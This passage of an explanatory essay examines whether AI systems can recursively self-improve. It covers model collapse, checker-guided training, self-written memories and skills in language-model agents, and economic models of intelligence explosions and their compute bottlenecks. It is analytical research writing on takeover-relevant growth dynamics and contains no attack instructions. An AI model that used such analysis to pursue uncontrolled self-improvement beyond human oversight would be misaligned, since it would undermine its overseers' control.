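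This is a good reply to the argument from inductive bias, because a system that can change its assumptions is not confined to those it started with. It is less useful as evidence about a system that improves by its own efforts alone. Scientists take in new observations, and their community has grown by training more people and has built better instruments. Science could also continue indefinitely with diminishing returns, so its success doesn't establish that each discovery makes the next one easier.

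The argument from experience is weaker than the number of failures suggests. Each new failure would count against self-improvement in general if the programs had failed for independent reasons, but the early programs all ran on small computers, with little knowledge and few examples. Doorenbos's seven Soar programs also slowed down for a shared reason, which a better matcher largely removed. Hall argues that, by the reasoning applied to AM, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life, because each new structure gives it a larger space to search.

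Hall concludes that unlimited learning is possible but that a sudden takeoff is unlikely, because it would take a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He also expected early human-level systems to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That forecast now looks wrong, since AI systems write proofs millions of lines long. He is still right that a system may learn a great deal and yet be unable to improve without limit.

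### Models that train on their own output

A language model that trains on text it has generated is similar to PRODIGY, since its training data contains only what it could already produce. But PRODIGY's proofs ensured that its rules were correct, whereas a model can train on its own mistakes.

A simple model shows why repeated training of this kind does damage. Suppose a program estimates the mean and variance of a quantity from 100 measurements, generates 100 artificial measurements from its estimate, and repeats the process on those. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per round. After 100 rounds, about 37% of it remains on average, and after 500 rounds less than 1%. Rare values disappear first, because a small sample often contains none of them.

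Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, known as model collapse, in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

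Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that collapse depends on throwing away the old data. In a simple linear model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one, but if the new data is added to everything that came before, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Keeping the old data prevents collapse but doesn't make the model better than its original data allowed.

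To improve, the model needs information about which of its outputs are good. Suppose it solves 10% of a set of problems and a reliable checker discards the wrong answers. Training on the remaining answers makes correct solutions more likely in the next round. Although the model wrote all of its training data, the checker added information the model did not have about which answers were correct.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method in 2025 to train R1-Zero. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, and simple programs rewarded it for answers that matched the known solution or passed tests. It saw no human examples of reasoning during this training. Its first-attempt success rate on a demanding high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

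A system can also set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model invent programming tasks and solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model received no outside problems during this stage. Average scores on separate coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The larger models gained more, but this comparison between models doesn't show whether any one model's gains would grow from round to round. All three had already learned from human text and code.

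Some of these gains may be savings in search, like PRODIGY's. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with such rewards did better than the original models on a single attempt, but that the original models often overtook them when allowed many attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, it has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training can raise that 2% to a high success rate, which saves search but doesn't let the model solve any problem it couldn't already solve with enough attempts. The same year, a group at Nvidia found that longer training on more varied tasks could produce a model that succeeded on some tasks where the original had failed however many attempts it made.

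A checker can also guide a model that doesn't learn between problems. AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean and uses the error messages to correct them. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that it proved 9 of 353 statements about Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements cover seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. A much simpler system, using just a language model and Lean's feedback, could also prove all nine statements, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

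These successes depend on a very reliable judge. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says Lean's kernel is a good judge of a language model's work because it follows literal rules, while the model relies on statistics. Most work has no such judge, and one that makes occasional mistakes becomes less useful as the problems get harder. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of the model's answers are correct, about 68% of the accepted answers will be correct. If only 1% are correct, that share falls to about 16%, and the model would be training mostly on its own mistakes.

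## Self-written memories and skills in language-model agents

At each step of a task, a language-model agent reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. Many agents can also save text in files for their own later use. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent has to find and read these files again to use what it learned, much as PRODIGY had to check its rules.

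The procedure usually has four stages:

1. After a task, a model reads the log and writes down what seems worth keeping. This may be a short note, a record of the whole solution, a function for a code library, or a skill, which is a folder of instructions that can include scripts.
2. The program stores the text, often with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a new task arrives, the program picks the stored items whose embeddings are closest to the task's, or the agent chooses from a list of one-line descriptions.
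4. The chosen text goes into the model's input, and the model reads it again at every later step.

Retrieving and reading a note takes computation, and the note saves computation when it lets the agent skip steps. PRODIGY's rules were correct, so a bad rule mostly wasted time, but a note can be wrong or irrelevant, and the agent may then fail a task that it would have solved without the note.

### When a memory pays for its tokens

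Suppose a task takes an agent 40 steps, and the model reads 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, or 200,000 in total. If a memory adds 1,000 tokens to every step, the agent reads 204,000 tokens over 34 steps and 198,000 over 33, so the memory reduces the total only if it shortens the task to 33 steps or fewer. A thousand tokens is a realistic size for a memory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, examined about 767,000 public skills and found that the median instruction file had roughly 1,200 tokens.

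Caching makes the memory cheaper. A model provider can save its computation on the beginning of an input and charge less when a later input begins the same way. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that built the Darwin Gödel Machine) measured the savings with GPT-5.1. The cache supplied 91.8% of the input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6%, which implies that a cached token cost about a tenth of the normal price.

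At that price, a cached memory of 1,000 tokens costs as much per step as 100 ordinary tokens, and the task needs to shrink only to 39 steps. But most of an agent's other input also repeats from one step to the next. If the cache also covers 4,000 of the original 5,000 tokens, a step costs as much as 1,400 ordinary tokens without the memory and 1,500 with it, so the task has to shrink to 37 steps. An agent that retrieves different notes at every step loses much of the discount, and caching doesn't reduce the cost of the tokens that the model writes.

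### Keeping everything, and keeping what worked

The closest modern parallel to the old experiments is *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each began with 100 to 180 example solutions and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. For each task, the agent read the one to four most similar stored solutions.

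The experimenters varied what the agents stored. In the strict version, an agent kept a solution only if it agreed with the known right answer, which stood in for a human check. In a looser version, a language model judged the solutions. Some versions also deleted a record if the tasks that had used it turned out badly on average. The table gives success rates:

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
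|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What a model approved, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Only correct solutions | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Only correct solutions, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Two of the three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing, and the third did about the same. The problem was the content of the records rather than the amount of reading, because an agent retrieved the same number of records per task however large its memory became. When a stored task closely resembled the new one, the agents tended to produce a similar solution, whether or not the stored solution was right. Xiong and colleagues saw the same tendency in the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

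Copying of this kind lets errors multiply. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks when the example it retrieves is correct and 20% when the example is wrong. It starts with only correct examples, so it solves 60%. If it stores all its solutions, right or wrong, and uses them as its next set of examples, it solves 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. It solves 38% in the round after that, and the rate eventually settles at 33%. An agent that stores only its correct solutions stays at 60%, and can improve as its memory gains closer matches for new tasks.

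Deleting records by their past results is the nearest thing here to PRODIGY's utility filter, and its benefit depended on the judge. It helped all three agents with the strict judge, but lowered the network agent's success rate by more than seven points with the language model as judge. Accuracy on hospital records was highest, at 42.9%, when memory records that the agent rarely retrieved were also deleted. The remaining memory held 248 records, about a tenth as many as the memory that kept everything, and gave more than three times the accuracy.

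The deletion rule judges a record by the results of the tasks that used it, and doesn't compare them with how those tasks would have gone without the record. Gratch and DeJong would have recognized this fault. Suppose one record raises success on hard tasks from 10% to 30%, and another lowers success on easy tasks from 95% to 90%. With a threshold of 50%, the agent deletes the useful record and keeps the harmful one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a method with a similar score, which counts a skill's successes only when the agent retrieved it. The method periodically removes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills with enough history.

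COMPOSER could measure a rule's effect within a single search, but an agent's log doesn't show what the agent would have done without a note. The direct test is to run the task with and without the note, as *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) does for skills, using matched runs. The paper also starts from the observation that the same skill can help on one task and hurt on another, so even an accurate average can hide a lot of variation between tasks.

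### Playbooks built from feedback

The strongest positive result comes from ACE, the system in *Agentic Context Engineering*. ACE keeps its knowledge as a list of short entries, each with counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. It uses a language model in three roles: attempting a task, drawing lessons from the attempt, and turning those lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the list and removes near-duplicates. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model.

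AppWorld tests whether agents can operate everyday applications such as email by writing code. FiNER asks a model to label items in financial documents, and Formula asks it to do financial calculations. ACE first built its list on training tasks and then worked on separate test tasks:

| Test | No list | List built with known answers | List built without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
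| FiNER | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| Formula | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |

On AppWorld, ACE hardly needed the known answers, because code that fails to run already provides feedback. FiNER provides no such feedback, and the gain there almost vanished without the answers. When ACE updated its list during the test, again without answers, it scored 67.3% on FiNER, 3.4 points below the model with no list. Under the same conditions, an older system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, scored below the model with no list on both financial tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends on the quality of its feedback.

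An agent that rewrites its own memory can quickly lose what it has learned. Dynamic Cheatsheet has a model rewrite the whole memory after each task. In one AppWorld run, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the success rate was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no memory. ACE avoids this by editing individual entries, much as Soar could add a chunk without changing the others.

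Such gains deserve some suspicion because earlier ones did not hold up well. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems meant to build libraries of reusable tools or lemmas for mathematics, and found that neither directly reused what it had learned. A follow-up on one of them by Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), *LLM Library Learning Fails*, called for comparisons in which the system without a library gets the same amount of computation. ACE does fairly well by that standard. GEPA, a rival method that also improves a model's instructions, reached 46.4% on AppWorld after 1,434 practice attempts, while ACE reached 59.4% after 357, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain ACE's result.

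### Context files for coding agents

Many programmers now keep a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how a project is organized and how to test it. An agent can also write this file itself by looking through the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with no file, with a file written by the agent's own model, and with a file written by the project's developers. The agents ran on Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder.

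On 300 tasks from well-known projects, model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points and raised the cost by 20%. On 138 tasks from less familiar projects, they lowered it by 2 points and raised the cost by 23%. Neither change in success was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and 0.37), but both cost increases clearly were. Developers' files, available only for the smaller set, raised success by 2.4 points (p = 0.21) and the cost by up to 19%. They did significantly better than the model-written files (p = 0.038).

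The files did not reduce the number of steps. With Sonnet 4.5, an average task on the less familiar projects took 40.7 steps without a file and 46.5 with a model-written one, and the cost rose from $1.15 to $1.33. In the token example, a task of that length had to take seven fewer steps to make up for the tokens the memory added, but here it took almost six more. Most of the model-written files described the layout of the code, yet agents with a file did not find the relevant code any sooner. The agents followed the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more of the project. Some of that testing may have caught faults that the benchmark does not check for.

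The cost is less important than it looks in percentage terms. Averaged over the four agents, a developer's file added less than nine cents per task. If the gain of 2.4 points is real, each additional task solved costs about $3.50, far less than paying a programmer for an hour. For agents that do valuable work, a note's effect on accuracy usually matters more than the cost of reading it.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested context files written by developers with two newer models. Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its tasks without a file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri found that in the near misses, the agents had made engineering mistakes that information about the project would not have fixed.

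One file, which warned that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, did save time. With the file in its instructions, Sonnet 4.6 ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This result rests on five tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed no such effect, but the explanation is plausible. Without the warning, the agent could learn how long the tests take only by waiting for them, whereas a description of the code's layout repeats what a quick search would show.

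### Skills written before any attempt

SkillsBench includes the most striking negative result with recent models. Li and colleagues gave agents 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each agent worked without skills, with skills that people had selected and checked, or with skills that it had written itself:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
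| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The curated skills improved the scores of all 18 combinations of model and agent software that Li and colleagues tested, by an average of 16.6 points. That average probably overstates how much skills help in general, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no difference and chose unusually good skills. Even so, agents did worse with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

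The self-written skills are a poor test of learning from experience. The agent read the task and wrote its skills in a separate session, where it was told not to solve the task, so it had no results to learn from. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent used the skills immediately on that one task, so they never formed a library.

It is also unclear whether the text of the skills caused most of the harm. Li and colleagues audited 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. Unread skills cannot mislead an agent, so something else must explain part of the drop of more than 11 points for these two agents. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills took effort away from the task. The audit's best example of a harmful skill was one with an instruction to treat measurements as millimetres, which put the answer off by a factor of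 a thousand, but the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept that interpretation.

Other reports give smaller losses. *SoK* (2026) cites an average loss of 1.3 points for SkillsBench's self-written skills, and *Skill∞* (2026) finds a loss of 2.6. These figures are not directly comparable because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns, but none of them shows a benefit from skills written without feedback.

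Automatic methods can do much better. *Skill∞*, whose system optimizes skills automatically, reports these pass rates on SkillsBench:

- No skill: 45.5%.
- Self-written skill: 42.9%.
- Human-curated skill: 56.4%.
- Automatically optimized skill: 60.7%.

A model can therefore end up with better skills than people supply, but evidently not if it writes them down only once and doesn't check whether they work.

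### Retrieval, length and stronger models

Good skills help an agent only if it finds them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first required the agent to load curated skills, then let it choose which to load, and finally had it search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially across these settings, even though the right skills were always available. Large libraries therefore still need upkeep, but more because agents choose skills badly than because searches are slow, which was the problem for case-based planners in the 1990s.

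A library's contents also matter more than its size. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) split an agent's skills at their median measured utility and gave the agent one half or the other, with the same number of skills per task. On AppWorld, the agent solved 15.4% of the tasks with the more useful half and 10.2% with the less useful half. When the skills covered parts of tasks instead of whole tasks, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point. The agent reran the same tasks for this comparison, so some of the larger gap may be due to luck in which skills were rated more useful.

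The evidence on length is mixed. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points, and tasks with four or more gained about 10. The longest skills brought almost no gain, but only five tasks had them, and those tasks differed in other ways. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length in context files, and ACE did well with long lists. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system whose memories ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. Length probably does harm mainly when it comes from repetition or incidental detail. *SKILL-KD* (2026) uses the term "skill-bloat drift" for additions that are each correct but together make the useful rules harder to find, like the redundant rules in the eight-step problem. It addressed this by merging overlapping lessons, which in one case left six rules and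 522 words.

Stronger models seem to reduce some of the harm. In *SkillFlow* (2026), 11 models built up skills over a series of related tasks. Opus 4.6 came closest to steady learning, while weaker models such as Qwen tended to write a new skill for almost every task without improving much. The models differed mainly in how well they repaired bad skills, not in how they wrote them. Repair is still hard, though. In a test cited by *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), six agents had to update skills that new software releases had made obsolete, and the best scored 69.7%.

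But making models stronger has not been enough to remove the problem. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were among the best models in SkillsBench, and both did worse with self-written skills. When Gloaguen and colleagues had the two smaller models use context files written by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, their success rate rose by about 2 points on one benchmark and fell by about 3 on the other. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, so it is still unclear how much the newest models would gain or lose.

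### The utility problem without rule matching

Xiong and colleagues' results are a clear case of the utility problem in a system with no rules to match. Two of the agents became less accurate than they had been at the start because of what they had stored in order to improve. The problem can therefore occur outside symbolic programs, although here the cause was error rather than slow matching. The same agents improved when a reliable judge decided what went into memory, so learning from their own work does not inherently cause such losses.

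Evaluating changes does not ensure that an agent improves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports on an agent for physical tasks that considered 847 changes to itself and accepted 57. One of its skills grew to 3,056 lines but failed at its target task in all 486 attempts. If every attempt fails, a test of success cannot distinguish a useful change from a useless one. Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge does not help either, because it only makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

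Programs can do much of the routine upkeep of a skill library. *Selm* (2026) describes a system that tests new skills on separate tasks before admitting them and retires those that don't help. *SkillOps* (2026) reports that merging, repairing and retiring skills by fixed rules beat the strongest alternative by 8.8 points with no additional model calls. Both methods do essentially what PRODIGY's filter did, and they suggest that maintaining a skill library can take little computation.

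Returns may still diminish. When Xiong and colleagues limited the size of the driving agent's memory, each increase in the limit helped less than the one before, even with a strict judge. Like PRODIGY, most of these agents also get better at their tasks but not at learning. *Meta Context Engineering* describes a system that also improves the instructions by which an agent builds its memory. The system reached higher accuracy in training than ACE with about a fifth as many practice attempts. This improves the method of learning, but Good's argument needs each such improvement to make the next at least as easy to find, and one improvement over ACE cannot establish that.

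## How upkeep costs change models of an intelligence explosion

A simple equation illustrates how upkeep can stop a self-improving system, or make almost no difference to it. Let A be the system's capability, and suppose that it changes at the rate

dA/dt = a × A^p − u × A^q

The first term is the gross gain from the system's work on itself. The second is upkeep, the effort it spends on storing, consulting, testing and repairing what it has already built. The numbers a and u set the initial sizes of the two terms, and the exponents p and q set how fast each grows with capability. The equation is invented for illustration and does not describe any real system.

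Take two cases, both with a = 1 and u = 0.1 and both starting at A = 1. In the first, p = 1 and q = 2. In the second, p = 1.2 and q = 1. The table gives upkeep as a share of the gross gain:

| Capability | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | never reached | 2.5% |

In the first case, growth is fastest at A = 5 and stops at A = 10, where upkeep uses up the entire gain. In the second, upkeep becomes negligible and growth accelerates until A reaches infinity after about 5.3 units of time, compared with 5 without upkeep. No real system could reach infinity, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such a result as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

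Whenever q is larger than p, growth stops at A = (a / u)^(1 / (q − p)). The exponents affect that ceiling far more than the size of u does. Halving u in the first case raises the ceiling from 10 to 20, while lowering q from 2 to 1.1 raises it to 10 billion. Doorenbos's improved matcher in effect lowered q, because it largely stopped match time from growing with the number of rules. The utility problem is good evidence that the upkeep term exists and can outweigh the gain, but it doesn't establish the values of the exponents, since the same learning programs behaved so differently with a different matcher.

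Under the equation, whether a system grows can also depend on its starting level. With the exponents of the second case and u increased to 2, upkeep exceeds the gain only when A is below 32, so a system that starts at 10 declines, while one that starts at 40 grows without limit. PRODIGY and Eurisko may have been below such a threshold, in which case their failures would be poor evidence about more capable systems. But there could be other thresholds higher up. Ord points out that the net gain has to stay positive at every level, so a single range in which upkeep exceeds the gain would stop the growth.

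### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In terms of this equation, Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires p to be at least 1 and upkeep always to stay below the gain. The old programs don't test the thesis directly, because their capacity to design was fixed, but they show that a system can become less capable as it learns more. This is closest to Chalmers's worry that a more intelligent system need not be a better designer, and it gives a concrete way that could happen.

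Upkeep lowers Yudkowsky's k, the return on each unit of cognitive ability that a system reinvests. If a unit of ability yields 1.05 new units but maintaining them takes 0.1, k is 0.95 and the process dies out. If the gross yield is 2, the same upkeep only lowers k to 1.9, and the process keeps growing. So the utility problem bears on Yudkowsky's premise mainly if k would otherwise be close to one.

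His own evidence includes a case with high upkeep. *New report*, the announcement of his study, offers the growth of the human brain as evidence that larger brains brought increasing marginal returns in fitness, presumably because their wiring had improved. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a larger one could spread only if its benefits exceeded the extra food it required. This suggests that returns net of upkeep can stay positive for a long time. But evolution, like PRODIGY, learned by a more or less fixed method, so it is no better a test of what happens when a system improves its own method.

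In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the same question into two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose the system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

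Bostrom's formula can represent upkeep as lost effort or as added recalcitrance, but it cannot represent a system that gets worse, because the rate of change is positive whenever effort and recalcitrance are both positive. The formula would need a separate term for losses to cover the planners that learning made slower. PRODIGY also never reached what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system itself contributes most of the effort to improve it. PRODIGY's programmers supplied all the effort that went into its learning method.

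### How progress can speed up while ideas get harder to find

Economists have turned the returns premise into something they can estimate. In the version used by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of the software, for example how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes the effect of having more researchers work at once, and is below one if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves.

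The ratio r = λ / β is called the returns to research effort. When effort has grown steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Progress then accelerates if r is above one, continues at a steady percentage rate if r equals one, and slows if r is below one.

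For example, suppose a project has used 100 researcher-years so far and now has 100 AI researchers. Let λ be 1, and let the number of researchers double each time the software's efficiency does:

| Doubling | Researchers | Researcher-years needed (r = 1.2) | Time in years | Researcher-years needed (r = 0.8) | Time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 78 | 0.78 | 138 | 1.38 |
| Second | 200 | 139 | 0.70 | 328 | 1.64 |
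| Third | 400 | 248 | 0.62 | 780 | 1.95 |
| Fourth | 800 | 442 | 0.55 | 1,854 | 2.32 |

In both examples, each doubling takes more work than the last, so returns to effort diminish in percentage terms. With r = 1.2, the work required grows by 78% per doubling while the workforce grows by 100%, so each doubling still comes sooner than the last. With r = 0.8, the work grows by 138%, which outpaces the workforce, so each doubling takes longer.

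This changes what Good's fourth step requires. If a system spends the same effort on itself in every round, gains must stay at least as easy to find, but if its effort grows, they can become harder to find as long as effort grows faster than the difficulty. Effort could also grow faster than efficiency if better software made the AI researchers more skilful as well as more numerous. If effort grew with the square of A, progress would accelerate at any r above 0.5.

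Upkeep has the opposite effect. Suppose automated researchers spend a rising share of their time checking and maintaining earlier work, so that useful effort grows only as A^0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then increases the useful workforce by 87% instead of 100%, and the break-even value of r rises from 1 to 1.11. If upkeep always took the same share of effort, it would slow progress but leave the break-even value at 1.

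Researchers estimate r from software that human-run projects produced, so the estimates already include the upkeep of those projects, such as testing and repairing old code. The utility problem therefore gives no reason to lower r further unless upkeep's share of the work grows faster in automated research than it did in human research. PRODIGY and Soar provide little evidence on that question because their learners could not reorganise what they had stored.

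### Estimates of the returns to research

Several estimates come from research associated with Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then modelled how fast and how large the resulting acceleration might be. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for several fields of AI, as Ege Erdil and colleagues had done for computer chess. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, set these figures beside his own:

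| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

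Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. The evidence therefore leans toward acceleration after full automation but does not establish it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the work of Erdil and colleagues, which it describes as the most detailed study of software returns at the time.

The estimates may be too high because computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, so some apparent software progress may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. With compute held fixed, r could be lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training. Ho and Whitfill also measured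 research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias their estimates of r in either direction.

Even if r is above one, how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. Their projection assumes that r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears.

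But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord and Tadepalli both take λ to be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. With λ = 1 and the same r, β is 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the six-month difference comes entirely from λ, which can't be determined from the ratio r alone.

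### Efficiency and capability

A single measure of software quality also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because, on the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. For similar reasons, Ord says an efficiency model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

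Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks. Research can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the overall rate.

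His central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and the capability estimate ranges from 0.60 to 8.22. It depends heavily on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Under his assumptions, every doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work left to people. He also drew 200,000 sets of values at random from the input ranges, and in 49% of them both returns exceeded one. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

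Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. Growing upkeep would reduce those returns, because an agent that reads longer notes or runs more tests per result produces less with each unit of computing power. In Tadepalli's central case, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale while research input grows by 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. Those returns would fall to 1 if extra upkeep raised the computing power needed per useful result by a little over 6% a year. Whether upkeep grows that fast is unknown. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve more of Tadepalli's uncertainty than learning all his other inputs together.

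### When compute limits research

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for running the AI models that do the thinking. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and experimental compute count equally in research, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the compute stays the same. Research output then grows by very different amounts:

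- With σ = 2, it grows about 30-fold.
- With σ = 0.5, it almost doubles, and no further increase in labour could take it past double.
- With σ = 0, it does not grow at all.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, which would make a software-only explosion plausible. But when they allowed for experiments at the scale of the largest current models, the estimate fell to around zero, which would make such an explosion very hard to sustain. Their data on research compute and wages were too limited to determine which result is right.

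More efficient algorithms don't necessarily remove the compute bottleneck. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, an algorithm that makes both twice as efficient also lets developers double the effective scale of those runs, so the experiments have to grow too. But if small experiments are a good guide to large models, researchers can save most of that compute. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

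Bottlenecks such as a compute shortage change the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the returns to research, r, by two other quantities: how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, and how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. Acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds one. When compute is short, better AI adds little to effective research, so the second quantity falls and r above one is no longer enough.

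They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They roughly estimate that the returns to research are about one and that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to add about 15%. From a generous estimate of recent speedups, they calculate that each point adds about 9%, which would raise effort by only about 50%. They think the gain per point has been rising, so the present shortfall may not last.

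Acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose a lab divides its computing power equally between two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can at most double, however good that process becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they consider spurts likely because AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others. LEX-II's learning ended in much the same way, when a choice it could not learn about began to limit its performance. This kind of limit may be a better guide to automated research than the old learners' upkeep costs, although a system that could redesign itself might also improve the part that was limiting it.

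### The time each round takes

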